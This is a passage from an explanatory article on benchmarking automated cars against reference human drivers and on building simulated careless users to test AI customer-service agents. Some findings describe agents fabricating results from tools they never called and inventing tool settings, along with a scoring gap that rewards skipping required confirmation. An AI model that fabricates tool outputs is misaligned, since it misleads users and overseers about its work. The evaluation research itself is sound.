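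Attentive drivers vary a lot around this line, since the ramp-up time explains only about 30% of the variation in response times among the 36 drivers. Waymo can make NIEON quicker or slower by changing the 0.63, which Kusano and colleagues compare to choosing a different percentile of the human population. With 0.83 instead of 0.63, NIEON would respond after 1.38 seconds and hit the leader at about 3 m/s. Waymo uses a quicker NIEON for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles, but Kusano and colleagues don't give either value.

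Once NIEON responds, the simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome, so this makes the standard harder for the car to meet.

### Comparing the car with NIEON

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light or stepping out from behind a parked van. Of these, 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

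The testers count all collisions, and separately count those with a substantial risk of serious injury, meaning at least 5% in a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The car has to do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, so it can't make up for hitting pedestrians by handling cut-ins well. It must also match NIEON or do better over all conflicts with vehicles and over all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

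Scenarios in which NIEON always avoids a collision, or never can, do little to separate good driving from bad. Waymo checks for this by running NIEON with several response times. If the slower versions don't fail significantly more often than the faster ones in a group of scenarios, Waymo adds more scenarios to that group.

The car met the standard in both cities. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the result isn't a crash rate. The result also leaves out some consequences of human error. If the car stops hard for a pedestrian and an inattentive driver rear-ends it, that collision doesn't count. Kusano and colleagues explain that including such collisions would require estimates of how other people behave.

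Road testing also turned up mistakes that the scenarios lacked. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. The scenario library didn't cover 106 of them, about a quarter. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the library didn't include. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases.

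### Who chooses the yardstick?

Waymo built the reference driver, NIEON, set its response time, wrote the scenarios and reported that Waymo's own car had passed. NIEON isn't obviously a lenient standard. Kusano and colleagues report that it eliminated 84% of the risk of serious injury in reconstructions of fatal crashes where another road user started the conflict. But in the two-car example, changing NIEON's response time by 0.2 seconds changes whether a collision counts against the tested car. Without the actual response times, outsiders can't tell how demanding the test was. Waymo could largely answer this objection by publishing its results for a range of response times.

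NIEON also starts responding only after something surprising has happened, so the comparison may miss careless driving beforehand. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Police said first responders had reported no injuries. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, whereas a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph, so impact speed can help show how well the car responded even when neither driver could have avoided the collision.

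Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Axios that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and wouldn't have needed a panic stop. A rough calculation shows how much a lower speed could matter. If an attentive driver takes 0.7 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², she travels about 6.6 metres while slowing from 17 to 14 mph. If she starts at 12 mph, she stops completely within 5.8 metres. So a comparison with a reference driver who starts at the tested car's speed can't show that the speed was too high. The US road safety regulator said it would investigate whether the car had shown appropriate caution.

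NIEON seems to start from the situation the tested car has created. In one group of pedestrian tests, new Waymo software braked earlier and harder than the old version, which also changed the time at which NIEON began to respond.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer reference driver, ReD, which it says can also anticipate risks and avoid entering a conflict. ReD uses the active inference model of Schumann and colleagues. The tests described earlier put that model in emergencies, so they are better evidence of how it reacts than of how well it anticipates. ReD doesn't need videos marked by hand, which removes one step where Waymo's staff had to use their judgement. Four of the seven researchers behind the model work at Waymo, but the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can run the benchmark themselves.

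### A licensing test for cars

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe on the 14 scenarios of their Driver Licensing Test, which they designed for testers independent of the manufacturer. The scenarios represent 71.5% of the crash types recorded in the area around Ann Arbor. The researchers use the braking that each situation requires instead of a reference driver.

For a car that cuts in and then holds a steady speed, the required deceleration is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. If the tested car is 10 metres behind and closing at 5 m/s, it must brake at 1.25 m/s². Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and used the human drivers' braking to define five levels of risk.

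| Risk level | Braking required, compared with the recorded drivers | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Among the gentlest 20% | No |
| Low | Between the gentlest 20% and the hardest 10% | Yes |
| Mid | Among the hardest 10%, but not the hardest 1% | Yes |
| High | Among the hardest 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | Harder than any recorded driver braked | No |

These levels measure how hard people braked, which may be much less than they were capable of. Most drivers brake gently for a cut-in because that is enough. Wang and colleagues make a related point about reference drivers, that routine driving shows typical behaviour and only critical situations show the best a driver can do. The "infeasible" level could therefore excuse a car for collisions that an alert person would have prevented.

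The required deceleration can also make a case look too easy, because it leaves out reaction time. A car closing at 10 m/s from 15 metres away must decelerate at 3.3 m/s² if it brakes at once. If it brakes 1 second later, only 5 metres remain and it must decelerate at 10 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios according to the paper's abstract and results table, but the introduction gives the number as eight. It passed 499 of the 723 individual cases. Some of the failures were plainly Autoware's fault. In one case, a vehicle turned left across its path and Autoware needed to brake at more than 4.3 m/s². It started braking within a second but never exceeded 3 m/s². In another, a pedestrian was 14.7 metres away and the risk level was low, but Autoware braked late and reached only 2.5 m/s².

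It also failed all 51 cases in which an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane. That result is harder to interpret, because most people in the Leeds driving simulator also crashed when a car came straight at them. Running a reference driver through the same 51 cases would show how many a person could have avoided.

The pass rule is very strict. A single collision in any of a case's three runs fails the scenario, and failing any scenario fails the whole test. A car with a 1 in 1,000 chance of colliding in each run would fail the test about 89% of the time, and adding more cases would raise that figure. Waymo's rule allows the car to collide as often as the reference driver does. The strict rule is easier for outsiders to check, but it doesn't show whether a careful human would pass.

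Liu and colleagues also tried two of the scenarios on a test track with a Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving software. The car passed all ten cases. This showed that the method works on a commercial car, but ten cases are far too few to judge the car itself.

### Foreseeable and preventable

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's constant attention. According to Wang and colleagues, such a system should perform at least as well as a careful and competent human driver. The regulation includes two models of this driver, one with a set reaction time and the other called the fuzzy safety model. To develop the first, Japanese experts asked trained drivers to make emergency stops. Both models avoid collisions only by braking, so they don't show which collisions a driver could have prevented by swerving.

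To apply the standard, a tester first uses recorded traffic to decide which gaps and speeds are reasonably foreseeable. The tester then runs the driver model through cut-ins, sudden braking and cases where the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one. If the model avoids a foreseeable collision, the automated car should avoid it too.

Setting the limits of foreseeable behaviour takes judgement as well as data. Recordings might show that drivers cut in with less than 5 metres to spare once in a million miles, but someone still has to decide whether that is often enough to matter. Wang and colleagues note that the limits depend on how much risk people accept and how often they meet the situation.

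The standard IEEE 2846 (2022) covers what a car should assume about other road users before anything goes wrong. It lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must include, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but leaves the values open. These values affect how much room a car keeps in everyday driving. A car that is travelling at 15 m/s, needs 1 second to respond and can brake at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 15 metres if it assumes that the car ahead can brake no harder than that, but nearly 20 metres if it assumes 8 m/s². More optimistic assumptions therefore leave the car less room when another road user makes a mistake.

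### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for fully automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which serve countries with different approval systems. Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

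UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that an automated car must match or exceed a competent human driver. The draft global regulation quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision". It also requires the car to respond to relevant events and to try to reduce the severity of collisions it can't avoid. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. A car that fails to brake for someone else's mistake hasn't clearly caused the collision, so the comparison with a human driver matters most when other people are careless.

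Regulation 185 also covers how other road users behave. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* mention an annex that lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. When an expert proposed counting animals as road users, others questioned whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, along with track tests and real-world trials, but they must show that their simulation tools are credible. For tests of human error, this should include evidence that the simulated people make realistic mistakes.

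According to the same session reports, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the car is safe, and on monitoring after release than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. An amendment proposed for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, without presuming any one approach to be better. Other companies could then choose their own reference driver, as Waymo does, and authorities could approve two cars after comparing them with quite different drivers. But a manufacturer could also adopt a better reference driver than Regulation 157's models, which don't swerve, without waiting for the law to change.

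### Foreseeable misuse of other AI systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse of an AI system as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't exclude deliberate acts, so it can include violations as well as slips and mistakes.

Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of such misuse. The original law set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems and August 2027 for those in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An agent that exchanges water bottles or books flights would usually fall outside the high-risk categories.

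The Act has no counterpart to the reference driver. For a customer-service agent, a natural equivalent would be a careful human clerk with the same records and permissions. A customer might mean to cancel her June booking but type "July". If she has only a June booking, a careful clerk would notice the mismatch and ask, so an agent that cancels something anyway has failed. If she has bookings in both months, the clerk couldn't tell from her message that anything was wrong, but he might still read the July booking back to her before cancelling it, which would give her a chance to notice the mistake.

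## How are simulated users for AI agents built and made to behave carelessly?

A tester who wants to know whether an agent would catch a customer typing "July" when she means June needs a simulated customer who makes that slip. Typical simulated users don't, because they are language models that are given a goal and instructions and mostly do as they are told. Researchers have made simulated users vague, rude, chatty and slow to give details, but have less often made them sincerely wrong about something, partly because it is then harder to define what the agent should have done.

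### One conversation in τ-bench

τ-bench, the benchmark that Yao and colleagues introduced, has 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 at an airline. One of the shop tasks is the water-bottle return from the first section. The hidden instructions tell the language model that it is Mei Davis, give her postcode and name the other two items, a pet bed and an office chair, which she wants to exchange for the cheapest versions. If she can't have both the return and the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

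The agent sees none of this. It has a written policy and 15 tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that records a return. A successful conversation would go roughly like this:

1. Mei asks for the return and the exchange. The agent asks who she is and finds her account from her name and postcode.
2. The agent looks up her order and the prices of other pet beds and chairs. Mei sees only its messages, so she doesn't know what it has checked.
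3. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent explains this and tells her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. Mei chooses the return. The agent asks her to confirm, then calls the return tool with the order number, the item and her credit card.
5. The model playing Mei judges that she has what she wanted and produces a marker that ends the conversation.

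A program then calculates the score:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the shop's database exactly matches the correct final state, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain both amounts. An agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm breaks the policy but can still score 1. This gap is important when testing carelessness because the confirmation is a customer's last chance to notice her mistake.

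This kind of scoring needs a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran an agent on each task and reworded the customer's instructions until they could find no ambiguity. The standard prompt, which Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) reuse, also tells the simulated customer to reveal only what the current step needs. She is told to say she doesn't remember any detail missing from her instructions, so she may not know her order number but never gives a wrong one.

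Some of the carelessness was unintended. One simulated customer wanted a dimmer lamp and accepted the agent's wrong recommendation without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that agents have to cope with this. But a language model's lapses, like the collisions in learned traffic models, can look human without occurring as often as human errors or in the same situations. They are also common. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, found errors in 40–47% of conversations with the simulated user it inherited from τ-bench.

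### Agendas and shared controls

Older simulated users followed rules. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that gave the user a goal and an agenda, a list of pending actions that determined the user's next move. A user booking a restaurant might have to name the area, then give the number of guests, then ask for a reference number. According to Kim and colleagues, research on errors in such conversations dealt mainly with speech recognition. For example, the simulated user says "Boston" and an error model passes "Austin" to the booking system. This is a useful test for a telephone service, but it doesn't simulate a mistake by the user.

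In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that τ²-bench adds telecom tasks in which the user also has tools, as in technical support, where the customer is holding the phone. Simulated users can therefore take careless actions as well as send careless messages. For example, the agent might ask a customer to turn off airplane mode, and she might turn off Wi-Fi instead and report that airplane mode is off. A good agent would check the phone's status before moving on.

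The telecom tasks restrict what the simulated user can do. *MultiVerse* reports that the share of conversations with simulator errors fell to 16%, and *τ²-bench* attributes the drop to those restrictions. A tester who wants the Wi-Fi slip would have to add it on purpose. This is better than waiting for the language model to make the mistake by accident, because the tester then knows which conversations contain it.

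### Giving the user a personality

The easiest way to make a simulated user less ideal is to describe a less ideal person in the prompt. *ECom-Bench* (2025) varied a customer's mood, patience and clarity in 20 tasks that its developers picked because these traits mattered in them. A GPT-4o agent succeeded in 58.3% of attempts when customers were calm, patient and clear. Its success rate fell to 55.0% when they were angry, 48.1% when they were impatient, 45.0% when they were vague, and 40.0% when they were all three.

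The experiment is small, and if each task ran three times, the effect of anger amounts to two conversations out of 60, which could easily be chance. The larger effect of vagueness is easy to explain. A vague customer leaves out information the agent needs, while an angry one can still give the right order number.

*AgentWorld* (2026) builds populations of users this way. It gives each user scores from 0 to 1 for broad personality traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and turns each score into one of five levels from very low to very high. Testers can add traits such as patience. To generate hundreds of users, the program draws each score from a bell curve whose average and spread the tester chooses, so the mix of users is only as realistic as the tester's guess. A personality score also doesn't determine what a person will get wrong. One impatient customer might skip the agent's summary,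 while another who is equally impatient might give the wrong date, and those errors call for different safeguards.

*SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the driving method of the same name) gives simulated customers business details, such as their budget and authority to make decisions, and material from the company's own web pages and product lists. With a sales agent, the full method found 38.6 different faults on average, compared with 29.0 without the customer profiles and 13.6 without the company's material. For a shopping agent, the figures were 18.0, 14.4 and 13.0. A language model compiled the lists of faults, and in a validation sample about a quarter of the faults it listed didn't match any that human experts had identified.

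Knowledge of the company's products made more difference than the customer profiles, probably because well-informed customers can ask more specific questions. This makes SAGE good for finding faults, but it also makes the simulated customers less like careless ones, since many real customers haven't read the web page.

Prompting also only partly changes how a model trained to be a helpful assistant behaves. Naous and colleagues told such models to spread out their information, avoid long messages and make occasional typing errors. The simulated user then asked a quiz question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided answering its own question only 39% of the time. A model that slips back into helping will also tend to supply the details that a careless customer would forget.

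### Instructions in pieces

People often leave out a detail at first and add it later. The 2025 paper *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* simulates this by splitting a complete instruction into pieces and spreading them over several messages. For example, it splits one airline task into a request for the cheapest economy flight, the customer's ID, the route from Atlanta to Philadelphia, the new date (a day later than the original) and the payment method.

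Every piece is true, and together they contain the same information as the full instruction, but the agent may act before it has all of them. An agent that books the cheapest flight before it hears about the date may have to undo the booking, and some actions can't be undone. Yao and colleagues describe a τ-bench conversation in which a customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items". The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent should have collected the full list first. Instead, it exchanged one item immediately and could no longer exchange the other.

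### Four difficult behaviours

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts extra programs around the simulated user. It starts from τ-bench's design, with GPT-4.1-mini playing the user, and splits the user's goal into pieces of information. After each message, a tracker records which pieces the user has passed on. If the user tries to leave before passing on all of them, another program adds the missing pieces to the user's message. A further check stops the user from leaving while the agent still has something to do, such as making a booking the user has just approved.

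The researchers then add one of four behaviours:

- **Unavailable services.** A language model reads the user's goal and invents three extra requests that the agent's tools can't meet, such as a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no seat option.
- **Tangential talk.** The user adds questions or opinions that have nothing to do with the task, based on a randomly chosen persona. If the agent ignores them, she complains.
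- **Impatience.** The user may lose her temper when the agent reports a failure, or when she has given all the information and the task still isn't done. The probability rises each time this happens, and once angry she stays cynical. She insults the agent, threatens it or tells it to hurry.
- **Incomplete messages.** The user writes something very short, such as "Book train, 2", or sends a message before finishing it, such as "I want to res". The tracker marks whatever was cut off as unsaid, so she has to give it later.

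They tested five agents on 89 scenarios from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains, and on 157 from τ-bench. They ran each scenario four times. The agents are now well out of date, so the scores show how models of that generation performed. The table gives success rates for two of the agents, and the average relative fall in success rate for all five over both sets of scenarios.

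| Simulated user | GPT-4.1-mini, MultiWOZ | GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench | Qwen3-235b, MultiWOZ | Qwen3-235b, τ-bench | Average relative fall, all five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 92.7% | 45.5% | 77.8% | 41.4% | |
| Unavailable services | 89.3% | 41.7% | 62.4% | 36.8% | 12.3% |
| Tangential talk | 89.3% | 39.5% | 57.3% | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Impatience | 90.7% | 45.1% | 69.4% | 37.6% | 10.6% |
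| Incomplete messages | 88.2% | 45.4% | 69.9% | 39.3% | 17.7% |

The 29.1% fall for tangential talk is relative to each agent's success rate with cooperative users. The average absolute fall is about 11 percentage points, and weak agents strongly influence the relative figure. For instance, GPT-4.1-nano's success rate on MultiWOZ fell from 23.6% to 9.8%, a relative fall of 58%.

Some of the harm from chatting comes from the test's step limit. An agent fails if it hasn't finished within 30 steps, and complaints from an ignored user use up steps. When Shim and colleagues raised the limit to 50 steps on MultiWOZ, the gap between cooperative and tangential users shrank from 21 to 13 percentage points for one Qwen model and from 14 to 10 for GPT-4.1-nano. Most of the gap remained, so distraction also seems to harm these agents' work. But an agent that politely ignored small talk would do better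 with users who didn't mind being ignored.

When agents got requests they couldn't meet, several kept fetching the same tool documentation, and Qwen3-235b began to invent results from tools it hadn't called. When users sent incomplete messages, agents made up tool settings on MultiWOZ, where they had to look up the documentation, but hardly ever on τ-bench, where they had it from the start. A developer could act on these findings without knowing how often real users send incomplete messages.

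A simulated user can also combine behaviours. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on MultiWOZ fell to 76.1% with a user who both chatted and sent incomplete messages. The rate stayed at 87.6% when Shim and colleagues only described the same two behaviours in the prompt, which suggests that the model playing the user acted them out more mildly.

They also trained a small agent on successful conversations with cooperative users. It succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Adding examples of all four behaviours to the training raised the second figure to 85.7% without lowering the first. The training and test users came from the same simulator, so the improvement might be smaller with real customers.

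### What the tracker removes

Shim and colleagues discarded and reran any conversation in which the simulated user hadn't conveyed all the necessary information. This protects task integrity, which means that the simulated user's behaviour leaves the assigned task valid and solvable. Otherwise, an agent could fail because the user never gave the travel date, and the tester would wrongly blame the agent.

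The drawback is that simulated users never really forget anything. A customer who would never think to mention her gift card instead mentions it late, even if the agent doesn't ask. An agent that asks how she paid could then get the same score as one that doesn't. The simulated user should give the detail only when the agent asks a suitable question, so that the test can tell the two agents apart. The task would still be solvable, but solving it would depend on the agent asking.

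### Steering the model from inside

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change as the text passes through its layers. Researchers can alter a model's behaviour by changing these numbers directly. One common method is to collect activations while the model writes as an impatient person and while it writes as a patient one, and subtract the averages. The difference, *v*, is a direction that corresponds roughly to impatience. During a conversation, a program then replaces the activations *h* at some layer with

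$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *α* sets the strength. The 2025 paper *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* introduced TraitBasis, which applies this kind of steering to simulated users, with directions for traits such as impatience and incoherence.

Testers can turn a trait up gradually, and the added direction acts throughout the conversation, whereas a model may drift away from its prompt. They can also add directions together to simulate a user who is both impatient and confused. But they need access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models don't usually provide. As with the setting that made simulated traffic more dangerous, *α* doesn't measure how common such users are.

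Steering a model along a direction for confusion makes the simulated user sound confused in general, but it doesn't give her a particular false belief, such as that her flight leaves on Tuesday. If she does say Tuesday, the tester has to work out afterwards whether the steering produced a confused user's mistake or damaged the model's ability to follow its task.

### Learning from what people typed

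Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's side of a conversation, reversing the way assistants are trained. They took about 384,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise what each person wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM then learned to predict each of the person's messages from the summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the person would stop replying. A conversation with three user messages therefore gave four training examples.

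This is the same kind of imitation as in the traffic models, and it produced simulated users that behaved quite differently from prompted assistants. UserLM avoided answering its own quiz question 94% of the time. It was also much better than GPT-4o at predicting when a real person would end the conversation. Starting from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant worked better than retraining an assistant. *TRACER* (2026) reports that annotators could not tell a later trained simulator's conversations from real ones.

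The researchers then had GPT-4o attempt 65 mathematics and programming tasks with each simulated user, with ten conversations per task for UserLM. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM repeated itself more, varied more in how fast it gave information, and phrased the same task in more ways.

The 17-point fall can't be attributed entirely to realistic difficulty. UserLM's simulated users conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o's, so in some conversations the assistant may never have learned what it needed. UserLM also added its own demands in 44% of conversations. About a fifth of these demands specified names, such as calling a function "rabbit". If the grading program requires the original name, an assistant that follows the user's instruction will fail. Shim and colleagues' tracker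 would catch the missing information but not the extra demands.

UserLM also can't easily learn what a slip is. If a real person typed "July" but meant June and never corrected herself, GPT-4o's summary, which is based on the conversation, would describe someone who wanted July. The message and the summary would match, so the training data wouldn't show the error. Driving recordings have the same weakness when they show a car that didn't brake but not the driver's glance at her phone.

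Microsoft's *UserLM-8b model card* lists four guardrails that the researchers used with the model. They filter the first words of a message, stop the simulated user from ending the conversation, limit message length and block exact repetition. They make the simulation more usable, but they also rule out things some real people do, such as leaving abruptly or sending the same message twice.

### Complaints that explain nothing

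Customers may also be unclear after the agent makes a mistake. Kim and colleagues rewrote 98 τ-bench tasks so that each conversation starts with three prepared messages. In one example, a customer asks about a flight reservation and says, "Can you help me upgrade it?" The agent's prepared reply treats this as a request for business class, and she answers, "That's not what I meant." The tested agent then takes over and has to work out what went wrong.

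Some customers use "that" or "it" without making clear what the word refers to, some make requests with two possible meanings, and some contradict themselves, such as one who says she is at JFK airport in New York but is due to fly from Houston that afternoon. Others want services that don't exist, and they ask the agent to check whether it can help rather than complaining vaguely. Every agent faces the same problem because the opening of the conversation is fixed, but an agent may be trying to repair a misunderstanding it would never have caused.

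Kim and colleagues' remedy, ReIn, has a second language model read the conversation, look for these problems and add a paragraph of reasoning to the agent's context before the agent replies. This raised success considerably, and by more than adding recovery instructions to the agent's prompt did.

Without ReIn, the agents' success rate with ambiguous requests was nearly zero, but this doesn't reliably show how badly vague feedback affects them. To succeed, an agent had to meet the customer's goal and file an internal report on the misunderstanding, but the original instructions didn't mention such reports. An agent could therefore ask the right question, complete the task and still fail. For unavailable services, where the original instructions already told agents to pass the customer to a human, the success rate without ReIn was about 20%.

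### Users who are wrong

Most of these behaviours affect the user's manner or the completeness of what she says. In the taxonomy of slips, lapses, mistakes and violations, they fall roughly as follows:

| Simulated behaviour | Closest type | Is the user wrong about a fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Anger or small talk | None | No |
| Sends half a message | Slip | No |
| Gives a detail late | Lapse, later repaired | No |
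| Asks for something with two meanings | Often just saving effort | No |
| Asks for a service that doesn't exist | Mistake | Yes, about what the agent can do |
| Contradicts herself | Slip or mistake | Often |
| Asks for an item that is out of stock | Mistake | Yes, until the agent tells her |
| Gives a wrong value and corrects it later | Slip or mistake | Yes, for a while |
| Acts on a false belief | Mistake | Yes, throughout |

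Violations are missing. None of these users says that her manager has approved a payment when he hasn't.

Work from 2026 has begun to fill in the lower rows. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks set in a simulation of nine apps for things like shopping and music. Each task is an altered version of one that an agent could originally complete alone. Some alterations make the request vague. "Return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15" became "return the shirt I bought last week", with several shirts in the order history. Others make the request impossible, for example by removing the size the user wants from the shop's stock. In these tasks, the user starts with a false belief and changes her mind when the agent corrects it. A third group requires the agent to get approval before going ahead, for instance if a price has risen.

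The missing information goes into a list of questions and answers that only the simulated user can see. When the agent asks something, the model playing the user decides whether the question matches one on the list. If so, the model answers in its own words. If not, it says something like "Please decide it yourself". A program can then check whether the agent asked every question it needed to, which Shim and colleagues' tracker doesn't show.

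The best agent tested, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks, but only 35.7% of those that combined two or three of these problems. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks, and 78.1% when it had the missing information from the start. Much of the difficulty therefore came from dealing with the user. These agents were far stronger than the ones Shim and colleagues tested.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, includes users who give a wrong value early and correct it in a later message. This tests whether the agent can undo or update what it has done. It doesn't test whether the agent would have noticed an error that the user never corrected.

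*BASIS* (2026) simulates the most stubborn user. Its prompt gives a language model a goal, the true situation and a false belief that the user is sure of. Every action has to follow from that belief, and if an action fails, the user assumes she didn't try hard enough. For example, a customer who thinks her router is broken, when her account is actually suspended, might restart the router, then reset it, then ask for a new one. Her error is a mistake in Reason's sense. But the prompt asks the model for a fixed number of turns at once, so it seems better suited to testing whether an agent can infer the user's false belief than whether the agent can talk her out of it.

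Simulator developers have a reason to avoid careless users, whose errors could make a test task impossible. *ARGUS* (2026), a modern agenda-based simulator, includes a checklist for judging whether a simulated user is faithful to its instructions. The user fails if it invents an order number, mixes up the details of two items or says yes when the agent suggests the wrong email address. This is sensible for an ordinary test, but real people make all three errors, and a tester who filters out every such conversation will never see how an agent handles them.

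A tester could keep both the check and the error by writing down what the user wants separately from what she mistakenly says. The customer's goal would be to cancel her June booking, but her instructions would be to write "July" in her first message. The checklist would then accept "July" in that message and reject any other wrong date.

The tester also has to decide how the simulated customer can discover her error. If she has bookings in both months, the agent can't detect the error from its records, so her instructions have to say what she does when the agent reads the booking back. Every agent that asks for confirmation will look safe if she always notices the error, and confirmation will look useless if she never does.

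## How closely do simulated users match real people?

A tester can check a simulated customer by giving the same instructions to real people. If the instructions mention a June booking and some people type "July", the tester learns how often a simulated customer should make that mistake and how people respond when the agent reads the booking back. In 2026, two research teams had people play the customer in τ-bench. Agents generally did better with simulated customers, who were more polite than people and volunteered more information. The studies show much less about mistakes, because most of their measures concern how customers write.

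### 451 people play the customer

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Each person read a customer's instructions, chatted with an agent that used GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey about it. Three groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

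They combined their comparisons into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI}=\tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+E\big)$$

*D*₁ compares communication style, such as politeness and message length. *D*₂ covers how much information customers give and how early, *D*₃ how they ask questions and express doubt, and *D*₄ how often they show frustration, blame the agent or change their plan. *E* compares the survey ratings. ECE, the expected calibration error, compares how often the agent succeeds. To calculate it, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and average the gaps:

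$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|s_b-h_b|$$

where *s*ᵦ and *h*ᵦ are the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at level *b*, which has *n*ᵦ of the *N* tasks.

Each of the four behaviour scores is an average over several simple counts. For each count, the researchers compare the simulator's value *M* with the human value *H* using the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

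GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7. The score depends only on the ratio of the two values, so a simulator rate of 2% against a human rate of 1% scores the same as 60% against 30%. This would suit a measure of rare errors, but none of the counts measures whether a customer gave a wrong date or forgot a request.

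| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Questions and doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** |

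People scored below 100 because the three groups also differed from one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 16.7 points lower than people did. Communication style accounts for about 7 of those points, the survey ratings for about 4, and the agent's success rate for less than 1. Stronger models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

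The transcripts illustrate the scores. One participant, asked by the agent for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish the task and GPT-4o took three. In an airline task, a person whose agent kept looking at the wrong booking became blunt and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to help identify the right one.

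### Success rates and resemblance

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest completion rate would expect the agent to fail in 222 of 1,000 conversations with people, but it would fail in 364.

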